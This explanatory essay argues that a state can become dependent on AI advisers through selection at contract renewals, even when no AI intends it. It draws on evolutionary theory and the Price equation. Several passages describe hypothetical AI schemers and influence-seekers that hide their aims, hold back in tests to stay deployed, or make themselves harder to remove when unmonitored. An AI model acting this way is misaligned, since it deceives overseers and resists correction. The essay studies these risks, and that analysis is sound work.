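# How governments could become dependent on AI advisers without any AI intending it

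## What the argument claims

Officials and military commanders use AI systems to summarise evidence, compare options and draft recommendations. An AI adviser is an AI system whose analysis or recommendations they use when making decisions. A government with several advisers to choose from will often pick the one that is fastest, cheapest, most accurate or best liked. According to one argument, a government that keeps choosing this way can become unable to function without AI, even if no AI system ever tries to make that happen.

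Suppose a defence ministry tries four AI advisers for planning supply and troop movements. Each year it compares how fast they produce a plan, how well the plans hold up in exercises and how satisfied the planning officers are. It renews the two best contracts and drops the rest. The advisers differ a little in what they recommend. When officers ask how to move a brigade faster, one adviser proposes more drivers and another rail contract, while a rival proposes connecting the depots' stock records to the planning software and letting the software issue routine orders. The ministry connects the records. The adviser that can read them produces better plans the next year and wins renewal, and the other vendors adjust their products to match. After eight years, the ministry has cut its planning staff from sixty to fifteen, the officers who knew how to plan a movement by hand have retired, and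 only the software can read the stock records. When a network failure takes the system down for a week, the ministry cannot produce a deployment plan in the three days a crisis would allow. It became this dependent because officials picked the better performer at every renewal, even though no vendor built an adviser to cause this and no adviser had learned to seek it.

The ministry is invented, but governments already use AI advisers. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* describes several, including GovGPT in Switzerland and Redbox in the United Kingdom. It also reports that the German digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper that he often uses chatbots for one to two hours a day to structure ideas. These examples show use rather than dependence, and some of the use is light. In summer 2025 Redbox had over 6,000 users and about 30,000 messages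 a week, or roughly five per user each week.

### Terms

Integration means giving AI systems more of a state's tasks, data, workflows or decisions, as the ministry did when it connected its depots. Advice is pro-integration when it recommends more integration than a rival adviser would recommend in the same case. The term does not imply blame, since connecting the depots may have been the right thing to do. The score is the measure a government actually uses to judge an adviser, which may differ from its published criteria. Selection means keeping and copying some variants more than others because of how they perform.

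Here, an AI system counts as having intent only if it chooses its advice because the advice will keep or extend its own role, or the role of AI in general. An adviser that recommends connecting the depots because this gets the brigade moving sooner has no such intent, even if the connection later makes the adviser hard to remove. The firm selling the system may well want it to be hard to remove, but the argument does not depend on that motive or rule it out.

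A state is dependent on AI when it can no longer perform a function acceptably without it in the time available. Dependence can be worthwhile, as dependence on electricity mostly is. The exit cost is what the state would lose in money, time and performance by going back to working without AI. Lock-in is dependence that persists because the exit cost has grown too high, even when leaving would have been better. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), lock-in often comes less from technical superiority than from sunk costs, organisational routines, the difficulty of getting many parties to change at once, and sometimes small accidents of history.

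Dependence on one AI system also differs from dependence on AI in general, because switching to a rival model ends the first but not the second. By October 2025 the British government was winding down Redbox, partly because many departments could now use Microsoft's Copilot Chat for free. Departments could lose Redbox and keep using AI. The same distinction matters when interpreting the Pentagon's removal of Claude, Anthropic's model.

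### The premises

The argument has five premises.

1. Variation: the advisers available to a government differ in how far they favour integration.
2. Performance: advice that favours integration tends to score better.
3. Retention: governments keep and expand the advisers that score well.
4. Carry-over: the systems, prompts and workflows that replace an adviser inherit its tendencies.
5. Rising exit cost: each step of integration makes going back costlier, and the score leaves this cost out.

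The conclusion is that a state can become dependent on AI without intent on the part of any AI system.

If all advisers gave the same advice about integration, the ministry would have no differences to select between. If their advice differed but the difference did not affect the score, renewals would favour pro-integration advice only by chance. Retention can also fail, for example if a ministry extends whichever contract involves the least paperwork instead of selecting on performance.

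The leaning builds up only if it carries over from one generation of advisers to the next. Otherwise, the ministry might still pick a pro-integration adviser at each renewal, but each generation would start again from whatever the vendors happened to offer. The leaning could carry over through the model itself, or through the prompts, templates and data links that officials keep when they change models. On the first route, *Why do we need social singularity?* points out that choices about training data and post-training constraints can produce measurable differences in behaviour, and that these may pass to successor systems. It gives no estimate of how much would survive the change.

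Governments' dependence on AI advisers becomes harder to undo as it grows. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) describes one way this could happen, using principal-agent theory, the study of how those who delegate a task keep control over those who carry it out. Governments that automate administrative work may erode their own expertise, and reversing decisions based on AI then becomes costly and impractical even when performance falters. The passage is theoretical and leads up to a hypothesis about public support for AI. It makes the premise plausible but doesn't measure how hard it is to end the dependence.

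The second half of the exit-cost premise matters as much as the first. If the ministry counted the future cost of undoing each recommendation against the adviser that made it, advice favoring integration would win only where its benefits covered that cost. The ministry might still become dependent, but it would have seen the cost at each step.

A simpler explanation is that AI may just be good at the work, which could make a state dependent even if its advisers were all alike. The argument adds that selection among different kinds of advice also pushes states toward dependence. A ministry that cannot plan without AI is therefore weak evidence for the argument. Supporting it would require showing that advisers that recommended more integration were selected more often, and that they were selected because of that recommendation. Philosophers still dispute how much this kind of selection explanation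 explains.

### A modest claim and a strong claim

On a modest reading, the argument is only that this kind of dependence can happen. Showing this requires the five premises to be consistent with each other and to hold together in at least one realistic setting for long enough to erode the fallback. Variation among office chatbots and high exit costs in weapons procurement, for example, would not be enough, because they occur in different settings.

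The strong claim is that dependence by this route is likely, or that it is the main danger AI poses to states. Showing that it is likely requires estimates of how much advisers differ, how much those differences affect their scores, how often governments drop poor performers, how much carries over, and whether exit becomes harder faster than officials can make it easier. Confidence in each premise separately is not enough. A reader who gave each of the five premises an 80 per cent chance of holding in some ministry, and treated them as independent, would give the whole chain about a 33 per cent chance. The premises are probably not independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Showing that this is the main danger also requires comparing it with others, including deliberate misuse, AI systems that do have intent, and governments coming to depend on AI simply because it is useful.

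No known study tests the whole chain in any government. The evidence bears on the premises one at a time.

### Why a clean test for scheming is not enough

Researchers in AI safety worry about scheming, in which an AI system pursues its own aims while hiding them from its overseers. Suppose the ministry had hired evaluators, who examined all four advisers and correctly reported that none was scheming. The ministry would still have become dependent, because the dependence came from eight years of renewals, which an evaluator examining one adviser at a time would not see. The report would be useful, since it would rule out an adviser that gave bad advice on purpose. But because dependence can arise without scheming, an official who discovered it could not infer that some adviser had schemed.

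Other tests address the problem more directly. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) recommends that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge. It also recommends tracking over time how far the groups that settle decisions are still made up of humans, because no single change looks catastrophic when the loss is gradual. The ministry could apply a version of this by holding an annual timed exercise with the software switched off.

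### Where the argument comes from

The general idea that AI could do harm with nobody at fault predates today's chatbots. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to the habit of sorting AI risks into misuse and accidents. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, when a person misuses the system or the system malfunctions. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which means examining how a technology changes the incentives around it and how existing incentives shape the technology. They argued that changing one agent's behaviour would often leave the level of risk about the same.

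One of their examples is close to the ministry's situation. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian whom it had detected early enough to brake. Engineers, who felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They were working to a measure that gave safety too little weight. The argument about advisers uses both halves of this perspective. The government's score shapes which advisers survive, and integration then changes what the government can do without them.

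Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that tends to reach the same end whichever agents carry out its steps. For example, a group walking to a restaurant will still get there if one walker is distracted or different people take the lead. The 2022 forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats one idea from the structural-risk discussion as essentially the same. Critch's main story begins with rival software tools that recommend more profitable decisions to company managers. The tools spread because firms without them fall behind, and the firms automate until people no longer control them. In a variant, firms automate engineering before management, and the ending is nearly the same. This suggests that replacing one adviser with another may change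 nothing. But the story is about firms, with governments as struggling regulators, and it ends in human extinction, a far larger claim than a ministry losing its ability to plan. Critch and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagree about whether such a process would continue if every system served its user faithfully.

The account of selection comes from *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), which uses three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Selection operates wherever these conditions hold, whether on genes, web browsers or AI systems. Hendrycks calls the resemblance between versions "retention", but in the argument about advisers it is called "carry-over", and "retention" is a separate premise. That premise and the one on performance together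 meet the condition that some variants spread faster.

Hendrycks also separates selfish behaviour from selfish intent. A parasite that drives an ant up a blade of grass to be eaten has no plan; it does this because ancestors that did so left more offspring. Similarly, an AI system that is closely integrated into daily operations is more likely to last than one that is easy to switch off. In this example, being hard to remove is a trait of the particular AI, but in the ministry much of the difficulty comes from retired staff and converted records. A rival AI that won the next contract would therefore benefit from it too. Hendrycks predicts that AI agents will deceive and seek power, which the argument about advisers does not require.

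*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their people largely because they need them to pay taxes, staff institutions and comply with the law without constant force. States that live on oil revenue show how this tie between state and people can weaken when the need is smaller. AI could weaken it further by taking over the work people do for the state. The conference version, *Position*, adds that none of this requires coordinated power-seeking by AI systems, and that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it. The paper is about human participation across the economy, culture and the state, and its argument does not depend on selection among rival advisers.

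None of these works states the argument about advisers in full. The nearest precursor is Danielsson and Uthemann's *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023). They expect that financial regulators will not keep AI in a purely advisory role. Repeated success at routine supervision builds trust, the authorities come to rely on the advice, and eventually they may be unable to switch the system off because it performs vital functions. They also observe that the typical OECD country has a systemic financial crisis only one year in 43, so an authority could build up trust over decades of routine work before a crisis, when the advice matters most. Their account does not include competition between advisers that lean different ways. They also write that AI, "in a sense", "optimises to become irreplaceable", which comes close to assuming that the AI has an aim. The argument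 about advisers does not need that assumption.

Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, reaches a similar conclusion from Chinese administrative history. After the An Lushan rebellion of the eighth century, Tang emperors wanted military orders to travel faster than the civil service could carry them, so they turned to the eunuchs of the inner court. Over time these messengers gained authority to decide which reports reached the throne first, and this gave them much of the power to govern. Niu argues that modern governments may submit to AI intermediaries in the same way, voluntarily and for the sake of efficiency, without the intermediary having to rebel. The emperors did choose speed without foreseeing the consequences. But eunuchs, unlike the ministry's advisers, could want power for themselves, so the Tang case cannot show that dependence would have arisen without intent.

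## How selection can produce an outcome nobody intends

According to the argument about AI advisers, selection could bring about what the eunuchs' ambition brought about at the Tang court, even if the advisers want nothing.

### What makes an explanation a selection explanation

The members of a group may behave alike because each adapted to its surroundings, or because those that behaved differently left fewer successors. Jon Elster, in *Explaining Social Behavior* (2007), illustrates the second possibility with a population of 100 animals. Ten forage well enough to raise ten young each, and the other ninety raise five each. If the young forage as their parents did, good foragers make up about 18 per cent of the next generation instead of 10, and a few generations later nearly every animal forages well. Although no animal has learned anything, one can still say that they forage this way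 because it has better consequences, since those consequences determined which animals left the most young.

The advice a ministry receives could change in the same way. Each adviser might give the same kind of advice throughout its contract, but the ministry would still hear more and more of one kind because officials renewed some contracts and ended others.

Selection requires the three conditions that Hendrycks borrows, which are variation, unequal success, and resemblance between one version and the next. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, describes the third as heritable fitness, meaning that parents that contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring that also contribute more. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls Lewontin's list perhaps the most commonly cited summary of natural selection and offers two new formulations.

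Lewontin's principles don't require a particular mechanism of inheritance, so cultural inheritance would work as well as genetic inheritance. If officials copy an old adviser's prompt into its successor, that may be all the inheritance selection needs. Selection doesn't require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. Similarly, a ministry rich enough to renew every contract would still select among its advisers if it assigned some of them to new offices and tasks sooner than others.

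Under the principle about heritable fitness, a successor must inherit its predecessor's success as well as its habits. Selection for advice to connect depots therefore stops only after the ministry has connected them all, when the advice no longer gives an adviser an advantage.

Selection can also act at several levels at once, and the levels can conflict. In the mould *Aspergillus*, a mutant particle outside the nucleus suppresses the normal version, but cells that hold only the mutant die, so neither version takes over. Something similar could in principle protect states. A country whose ministries cannot plan without a network might lose a war, and its rivals might learn from that. But contracts come up for renewal every year or so, and wars that test a planning office are rare, so selection against dependence would be much slower than selection for it. Lewontin also warned that biologists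 in 1970 widely accepted, with almost no direct evidence, that selection acts on units other than the individual organism, and his warning applies here.

### Invisible hands and human intentions

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick called the explanation for such an outcome an invisible-hand explanation. It shows how a pattern that looks designed arose from the actions of people who did not have that pattern in mind. Nozick's main example was the state, which might grow out of private protection associations without anyone setting out to found one. He paid particular attention to filtering processes, which remove whatever does not fit the pattern. The ministry's yearly comparison of advisers is one such filter.

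Curren (1987), in *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered*, credits the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit with dividing invisible-hand explanations into "aggregate" and "functional-evolutionary" ones. An aggregate explanation describes how many separate acts add up to a pattern. A functional-evolutionary explanation shows why a pattern persists by describing a process that keeps what performs well. The argument about advisers needs both. The fall in planning staff from sixty to fifteen is an aggregate of separate decisions about contracts, data and retirements. A functional-evolutionary explanation is needed if the advice on offer leans further towards integration in the eighth year than it did in the first.

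People chose every step. Officials chose to connect the depots and to leave posts empty, and vendors chose to imitate the winner. This is consistent with the argument, which is only that the AI systems did not intend the outcome. Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for selection by people who do not have the result in view. A man who keeps pointers tries to get good dogs and breeds from the best of them, without any wish to alter the breed, but over time the breed changes. Elster quotes this passage alongside an account of boats by the Norwegian minister and sociologist Eilert Sundt, who learned of Darwin's theory on a visit to England in 1862. Sundt observed that no boatbuilder can make two boats exactly alike. Seamen notice which one handles better and recommend it as the one to copy. They know what they want from a boat, but none of them planned the design that results after many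 such choices.

If a minister foresaw the ministry's dependence on AI advisers and welcomed it, this would no longer be an invisible-hand explanation, because someone would have had the pattern in mind. The claim would still hold, though, because the advisers would not have intended the dependence.

Human intentions matter more as a possible check on this process. Elster describes fish that swim in scattered schools until a mutation makes some of them seek the middle, where predators catch fewer of them. The mutants leave more offspring, so the school grows denser, which makes it easier prey. A fish does better in the middle at every stage, but all the fish end up worse off. Natural selection cannot prevent this because it favors traits only for their present advantage. People can accept a loss now for a larger gain later, or prepare for a danger that has not yet arrived. Officials who see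 where the renewals are leading could pay for a fallback that improves nobody's score this year. The argument assumes that they won't, either through ignorance or because a fallback wouldn't count toward their score.

### Selection of a trait and selection for it

The traits officials look for in an adviser may differ from the traits they get. The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober (2008) defines two terms for this difference in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*. There is selection *for* a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, and selection *of* a trait when the organisms that have it do better on average, whatever the reason.

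Sober introduced the distinction in 1984 with his young son's toy, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Is Hodges' model a selection machine?* (2017). The toy is a closed cylinder containing a stack of discs, with holes that get smaller from top to bottom. Shaking it makes balls of different sizes settle at different levels, with the smallest at the bottom. If the smallest balls all happen to be green, only green balls reach the bottom. This is selection of green balls but selection for small size, because the balls' colour had no part in getting them there.

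The analogy has limits, and *From Toys to Games* argues against thinking of natural selection as a filter at all. Shaking the cylinder produces no new balls, but vendors do release new advisers modelled on the successful ones. The toy is still close enough for explaining what caused a given renewal.

The ministry selects for good results, and pro-integration advice may come along with them as green came along with smallness. Perhaps the vendor with the most capable model also trained it on a lot of writing by software consultants, who tend to recommend software. Officials keep the model because its plans work well in exercises, and so they also keep its tendency to recommend connected systems. Or the advice may itself improve the results, as in the invented ministry, where the connected stock records made the next year's plans better. Selection for a feature, in Sober's sense, depends on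 whether that feature caused the renewals, so this would be selection for pro-integration advice even if no official ever listed it as a criterion.

These two cases lead to different predictions. If the leaning merely accompanies ability, a ministry would be just as likely to keep an equally able adviser without it, and the leaning could fade. In the same way, a small red ball would drop to the bottom as readily as a small green one. If the leaning itself raises the score, an equally able adviser with less of it loses, and selection keeps favoring the leaning for as long as there is something left to integrate. The argument is stronger in this second case. To find out which case holds, someone would have to vary the recommendation while holding the adviser's ability fixed, because past renewals look the same either way.

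The philosopher Jerry Fodor denied that biologists can make this distinction. He argued that if two traits always occur together, nothing settles which of them selection was for, unless somebody is consciously choosing or there are laws about which traits are fitter. Sober answered that the causal facts settle it, just as the toy's construction does in his example. Fodor's doubt applies less to a ministry, because somebody there is choosing, and an investigator can ask the officials or read the contract file.

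### The feedback loop

AI companies sell more when advisers recommend more AI, and the systems themselves end up with more to do, but these gains don't by themselves explain why the advice is common. Elster has long objected to explaining behavior by its benefits alone. Anthropologists, for example, have credited revenge with useful effects such as keeping populations in check, but Elster replies that these effects, if they exist, may be accidental. Anyone who wants to explain revenge by its benefits has to show how the benefits keep people taking revenge, and Elster calls a feedback mechanism "indispensable" for this. Even then, the first act of revenge must have had some other cause.

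The same holds for AI advisers. Training or chance might explain why one of them first proposed connecting the depots, but what happened to AI later cannot. Only a recurrent pattern, such as the proposal's popularity in the eighth year, can result even partly from its own earlier consequences.

Elster once went further. *"Marxism, Functionalism and Game Theory" by Jon Elster* (2012), a blog post about one of Elster's papers, quotes his claim that functional analysis has no place in social science because "there is no sociological analogy to the theory of natural selection". The blogger thought this too sweeping, and Sundt's boats suggest that it is. Elster's later book makes a milder objection that is harder to answer. Whether selection explains anything about firms depends on how fast markets eliminate inefficient ones compared with how fast the business environment changes, and Elster thinks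 modern markets change too fast for selection to explain much. AI changes faster than most markets. A ministry that reviews its advisers once a year may find that the product it has just rewarded is already obsolete. The effects of selection could still accumulate, but only if the leaning carried over to the replacement.

The best-known reply to Elster came from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who was defending Marx's theory of history. Cohen held that a functional explanation rests on a "consequence law", which *quiz 6 answers*, an answer key from a course by the philosopher Daniel Hausman, gives as roughly "X's causing F causes X's presence or persistence". Cohen thought we can have good reason to believe such a law before we know the mechanism behind it. In a February 1980 letter to *The New York Review of Books*, he argued that people already explained the useful features of organisms by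 their usefulness before Darwin discovered the mechanism, and that the discovery vindicated them. Peter Singer, whose review had prompted the letter, replied that Darwin had made talk of usefulness unnecessary, because we can explain the giraffe's neck just by saying how differences in neck length affected survival and reproduction among earlier giraffes.

Cohen is right that we can have evidence for a law before we know its mechanism. But that evidence would have to be a long record of cases in which practices with the relevant effect lasted and practices without it died out. Nobody has such a record for states and their AI advisers, so the argument has to show the feedback loop itself. Singer's answer indicates that this requires an account of how differences in earlier advice affected which advisers officials kept, but no claim about what is good for AI.

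In the ministry, the loop begins when an adviser recommends connecting the depots. Its plans then improve more than its rivals' plans do, which leads to renewal and imitation. The loop closes only when the gain returns to the adviser that gave the advice, or to others like it, for instance because its software reads the new records best or because officers credit it with the idea. If the ministry had put the connected records in an open format that all four advisers could read equally well, every adviser's plans would have improved, and the one that proposed the connection would have gained no advantage. The ministry would still have become more integrated, and perhaps been on its way to dependence, but there would have been no selection for the advice.

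### Several motives, one record

In December 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris applied similar reasoning to the inside of a single AI system, in what they called the behavioral selection model. A cognitive pattern, in this model, is anything in the system that influences its actions. Training strengthens some patterns and weakens others. The model predicts that training favours a pattern to the extent that the pattern's actions cause it to shape the system's behaviour once people are using the system. To apply the model, one draws a graph of what a pattern's actions cause and looks for this effect.

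Very different motives can satisfy that condition equally well. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorts the best-adapted patterns into three families. A fitness-seeker wants to be selected, or wants something that leads directly to selection, such as a high reward in training. A schemer wants to be selected because of what it could do afterwards. A kludge is a bundle of narrower aims that happen to add up to successful behaviour. An adviser of this kind might simply have picked up a habit of pointing out missing data and proposing ways to get it.

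All three could recommend connecting the depots, in the same words. Eight years of renewals would not distinguish between them, just as the toy does not distinguish green from red. They would behave differently when circumstances changed. If the ministry stopped grading its advisers, the kludge would presumably keep pointing out missing data, while the schemer might take the opportunity to make itself harder to remove.

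Of these, the kludge plainly lacks intent in the sense used here. A system that only wants high marks from the planning officers also lacks it, because it cares about the marks and not about its role, though it isn't a faithful adviser. An influence-seeker, a fitness-seeker that will give up reward to stay in use, does have intent. So does a schemer that recommends integration in order to stay in use.

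Selection may itself produce systems with intent, which complicates the argument. The Redwood essay describes one way this could happen. In "honest tests", developers truthfully offer an AI system control over its own weights (the numbers set during training) inside an isolated container, and watch what it does. A system that wants reward now should give itself the maximum if it believes the offer. One that wants to stay in use has reason to hold back, since developers may not deploy a system that misbehaves. If developers then train against the misbehaviour they caught, they may be left with influence-seekers or schemers, which are harder to detect. A ministry that dropped every adviser caught promoting itself could make the same mistake, keeping the honest advisers along with any that promoted themselves more discreetly.

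How much this damages the argument depends on the claim being defended. The modest claim is that dependence can arise without intent, and advisers built from kludges would be enough to show that. A claim that an actual government became dependent this way is harder to defend. Its advisers might have had no intent in the first year but a good deal of it by the eighth. Selection would then explain how they acquired the intent, but the dependence would no longer have come about without it. Finding no intent in a test at the outset would therefore not settle the matter.

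Procurement alone may not go this far. A ministry that compares four products once a year probably makes too few choices to build up a new motive. Vendors who train on millions of user ratings apply far stronger pressure, so intent is more likely to arise in their training than in the ministry's renewals. Redwood Research considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will appear at all, partly because developers have techniques that help well-behaved systems score nearly as well. However, the behavioral selection model leaves out whatever an AI system might come to want by reflecting on its own aims, which could matter more than selection does.

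### Telling selection apart from its rivals

A ministry could end up dependent on AI in several other ways. Elster points out that an explanation must do much more than fit the facts, because many rival explanations will fit them too. He gives the example of the growing number of standing ovations on Broadway. Perhaps people who have paid $75 for a ticket need to persuade themselves that the show was good. If so, we should be able to observe fewer ovations when companies buy the tickets and give them to their staff.

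If selection is the cause, the advice a ministry receives should shift towards integration over successive renewals, and faster where officials replace low-scoring advisers more often. This can be checked, and each rival account predicts something different.

Officials could test whether the adviser is scheming by giving it the depot case twice, with the same facts about stock and transport, and changing only whether it would stay in use once the records were connected. If the recommendation changed too, that would point to scheming, because a habit that selection had favoured, with no motive behind it, should produce the same answer both times. The test would not show where the motive came from, and earlier selection could still be the source.

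A vendor may also tune its model to sell more AI. If it does this by copying whatever won last year's contracts, the tuning is part of the selection process. The rival explanation is that the tuning had nothing to do with past renewals. A tendency to promote AI would support that explanation if it appeared at full strength in one release, soon after a decision by the sales department, and did not grow afterwards.

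Officials sometimes want AI for reasons of their own, such as prestige or a promise to the finance ministry to cut staff. In those cases, the adviser's opinion doesn't affect their decision. It would be good evidence of this if they connected the depots even when their highest-scoring adviser recommended against it.

If officials only ever had one adviser available, they had nothing to select between. Elster distinguishes constraints, which rule out choices beforehand, from selection, which eliminates those who have already made certain choices. A single supplier is a constraint. Dependence could still deepen through path dependence, as each year of use makes the next easier. The path-dependence explanation would gain support if ministries that had always had one supplier were as dependent as similar ministries that chose among four.

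Adoption on merit is the hardest alternative explanation to distinguish from selection, because both begin with AI that performs well. The difference is that selection favors advisers by a score that leaves out what it would cost to undo each connection to them. An auditor could review the ministry's decisions with that cost added to the price of each connection. If nearly all the connections still looked worthwhile, merit would be the better explanation of the dependence, even if selection had also influenced which advisers survived. If selection had pushed the ministry further than merit would, some connections should fail the audit, with more failures in the later years, when undoing them had become expensive.

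## A simple model of selection among advisers

Whether eight yearly renewals could noticeably change the advice a ministry receives depends on how much better some advisers score than others, and on how much of an adviser's leaning carries over to its successor. A small model shows how these quantities combine. The numbers describing the ministry and its advisers are illustrative, because nobody has measured them in a government.

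### Two kinds of adviser

Suppose the ministry uses two kinds of adviser. One favours integration and handles 10 per cent of planning requests, while the other is neutral and handles the rest. After each yearly review, officials give more of the work to the kind that scored better. Frank (2012) sets out the usual rule for such a process in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*. Each kind's new share equals its old share multiplied by its success and divided by the average success of all kinds. If success is proportional to the score, each review multiplies the odds of the pro-integration kind (its share divided by the neutral kind's) by its score divided by the neutral kind's score.

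A share of 10 per cent means odds of 1 to 9, and a share of 90 per cent means odds of 9 to 1. To get from one to the other, the odds must grow by a factor of 81.

| Ratio of scores | Reviews needed to go from 10% to 90% | Share after eight reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | about 90 | 14% |
| 1.2 | about 24 | 32% |
| 1.5 | about 11 | 74% |

Pro-integration advice would therefore dominate within eight years only if it scored far better than its rival. It would dominate sooner if officials were harsher than the rule assumes. For example, a ministry that renews two contracts out of four drops the other two completely, even if they were nearly as good.

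An adviser also takes longer to spread if it starts with a smaller share. At a ratio of 1.2, an adviser that begins with 10 per cent of the work needs about 12 reviews to reach half, and one that begins with 1 per cent needs about 25. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) calls this delay the seed penalty. An adviser with no share never spreads, because selection cannot increase a kind of advice that nobody offers. In the paper's model, the penalty disappears once existing systems can learn and pass on what they have learned, because improvement no longer depends on a better system replacing them. Vendors who imitate the winner have a similar effect. If a rival closes a fifth of the remaining gap each year, it will have closed more than four fifths of the original gap after eight years, however small the winner's share was at the start.

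Without such imitation, selection can be very slow. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model lines of AI systems that grow or shrink depending on how many copies their behaviour leads to, without assuming that any system intends to reproduce. In their simulations, after humans lifted restrictions on which systems may spread, the median time for the population to approach the mix that selection favoured ranged from 600 to 2,200 AI generations. A generation is a cycle of training and deployment lasting months to a year. The model's parameters are also illustrative, but the result is a reason not to assume that whatever selection favours will soon prevail.

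### The Price equation

Real advisers differ by degrees, and next year's adviser is rarely identical to this year's. The Price equation, which George Price first published in 1970 for use in genetics, allows for both:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is the share of an adviser's recommendations that favour integration, and w, the adviser's success, is how much of the next round's work goes to it or its successors. A bar marks an average over all advisers in use, weighted by the work each does, so Δz̄ is the change in the average share from one round to the next. Dividing by the average success, w̄, removes the effect of growth in the total amount of work.

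The selection term, Cov(w, z), is the covariance between success and leaning. It is positive when advisers that lean further towards integration tend to do better, and negative when they tend to do worse. As Gardner (2020) explains in *Price's equation made clear*, it equals the slope of success against leaning multiplied by the variance in leaning, so it is zero if all advisers lean alike or if success doesn't tend to rise or fall with leaning.

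The transmission term, E(wΔz), accounts for carry-over from one adviser to the next. Δz is the difference in lean between an adviser and its successor. Each difference is multiplied by w before averaging, so successful advisers count for more. If every successor leans exactly as its predecessor did, the term is zero.

Suppose three equally common advisers have leanings of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and success of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The average leaning is 0.5 and the average success is 1. Multiplying each adviser's success by its leaning gives 0.18, 0.50 and 0.88, which average 0.52. The covariance is this average minus the product of the first two averages, or 0.52 − 0.5 = 0.02, so with full carry-over the average leaning rises by 0.02 in one round.

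If vendors rebuild their products every year, each successor might move halfway back to 0.5. The most favourable adviser's successor would then lean 0.65 instead of 0.8, and the least favourable's 0.35 instead of 0.2. These changes don't quite cancel, because the more favourable adviser now does more of the work. The transmission term is −0.01, and the average rises by only 0.01. If vendors instead make every successor 0.02 less favourable, perhaps after complaints about sales talk, the average does not rise.

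Carry-over matters even more over many rounds. When it is complete, the average leaning passes 0.7 after 13 rounds, then rises more slowly as the most favourable adviser takes over and leaves less variety to select from. It cannot exceed 0.8 unless a vendor offers a more extreme adviser. When successors fall halfway back to 0.5, the gains stop accumulating almost at once. Even if vendors supplied enough new variety for selection to add 0.02 each round, the average would settle at 0.52, where each round's fall cancels its gain. If successors kept nine tenths of their predecessors' distance from 0.5, it would settle at 0.68. An earlier paper in Frank's series, *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011), describes this sort of balance between improvement through selection and decay in transmission.

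How faithfully systems are copied also decides the outcome when AI systems design their own successors and humans decide how much computing power each line receives. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) shows that average success need not rise in such a population, because a successor may have little in common with its parent. Success converges on the highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every system has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of faithful copies. A ministry makes such a copy when it renews the contract for an unchanged model. Evidence is needed to establish how much a new adviser retains from the old one when governments switch.

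### What the equation can and cannot do

The equation is true by definition, and Frank called it a mathematical tautology. Critics have compared it to a footballer's remark that you win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner answers that someone learning the game needs to know precisely this, and that the equation defines selection without predicting how much of it will occur. An investigator in the ministry could use it to decide what to measure. But the figure of 0.02 came from assumed values of w and z, and following the process further requires new values for every round.

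Another objection, made in *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim*, is that the equation fits a straight line to relationships that may be curved. According to Gardner, the slope and the variance give the right change in the average however badly the line fits. Both points matter for the ministry. If the three advisers' success were 0.9, 1.2 and 0.9, the covariance would be zero and the average leaning would stay at 0.5. An official who watched only the average would not see that the moderate adviser was displacing the other two.

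The equation also does not specify what the members of the population are. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "selection" only for whole trained models and their lineages, which people copy, keep or abandon, and calls the changes within one training run "development". This usage fits the ministry's renewals, but the equation also works within a training run if we treat the model's possible answers as the population and training as the process that makes some of them more frequent.

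In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and rewarded it only for answering correctly. When at least half the suggestions in training were right, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion on test questions. When a quarter or fewer were right, wrong suggestions had almost no effect on it. The equation accounted closely for these changes, but it did not forecast them, because it needed the model's probabilities after each training step as well as before.

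Following suggestions helped the model find correct answers when the suggestions were usually right, so this was partly selection for the habit, in Sober's sense. In a separate simulation, Soubki and colleagues made a trait more common among good answers without letting it affect the reward, and the trait still spread. A vendor's training could strengthen an adviser's leaning in either way before the ministry compared the adviser with a rival.

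### Noisy scores

Officials cannot directly observe which adviser is better, so they compare the results of trials, which vary. Suppose the better adviser's results are higher on average by 0.2 standard deviations (the standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely the results of single trials scatter). After one trial each, the difference between the two results scatters √2 times as widely as either result. If the results follow a bell curve, the better adviser comes out ahead about 56 per cent of the time. This rises to about 76 per cent with 25 trials each and about 92 per cent with 100 trials each.

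Suppose each review multiplies the winner's odds by 1.2, whether or not the better adviser won. Without mistakes, the better adviser would go from 10 to 90 per cent in 24 reviews. With one trial each, this takes more than 200 reviews on average, because mistaken choices undo correct ones. With 25 trials each, it takes just under 50.

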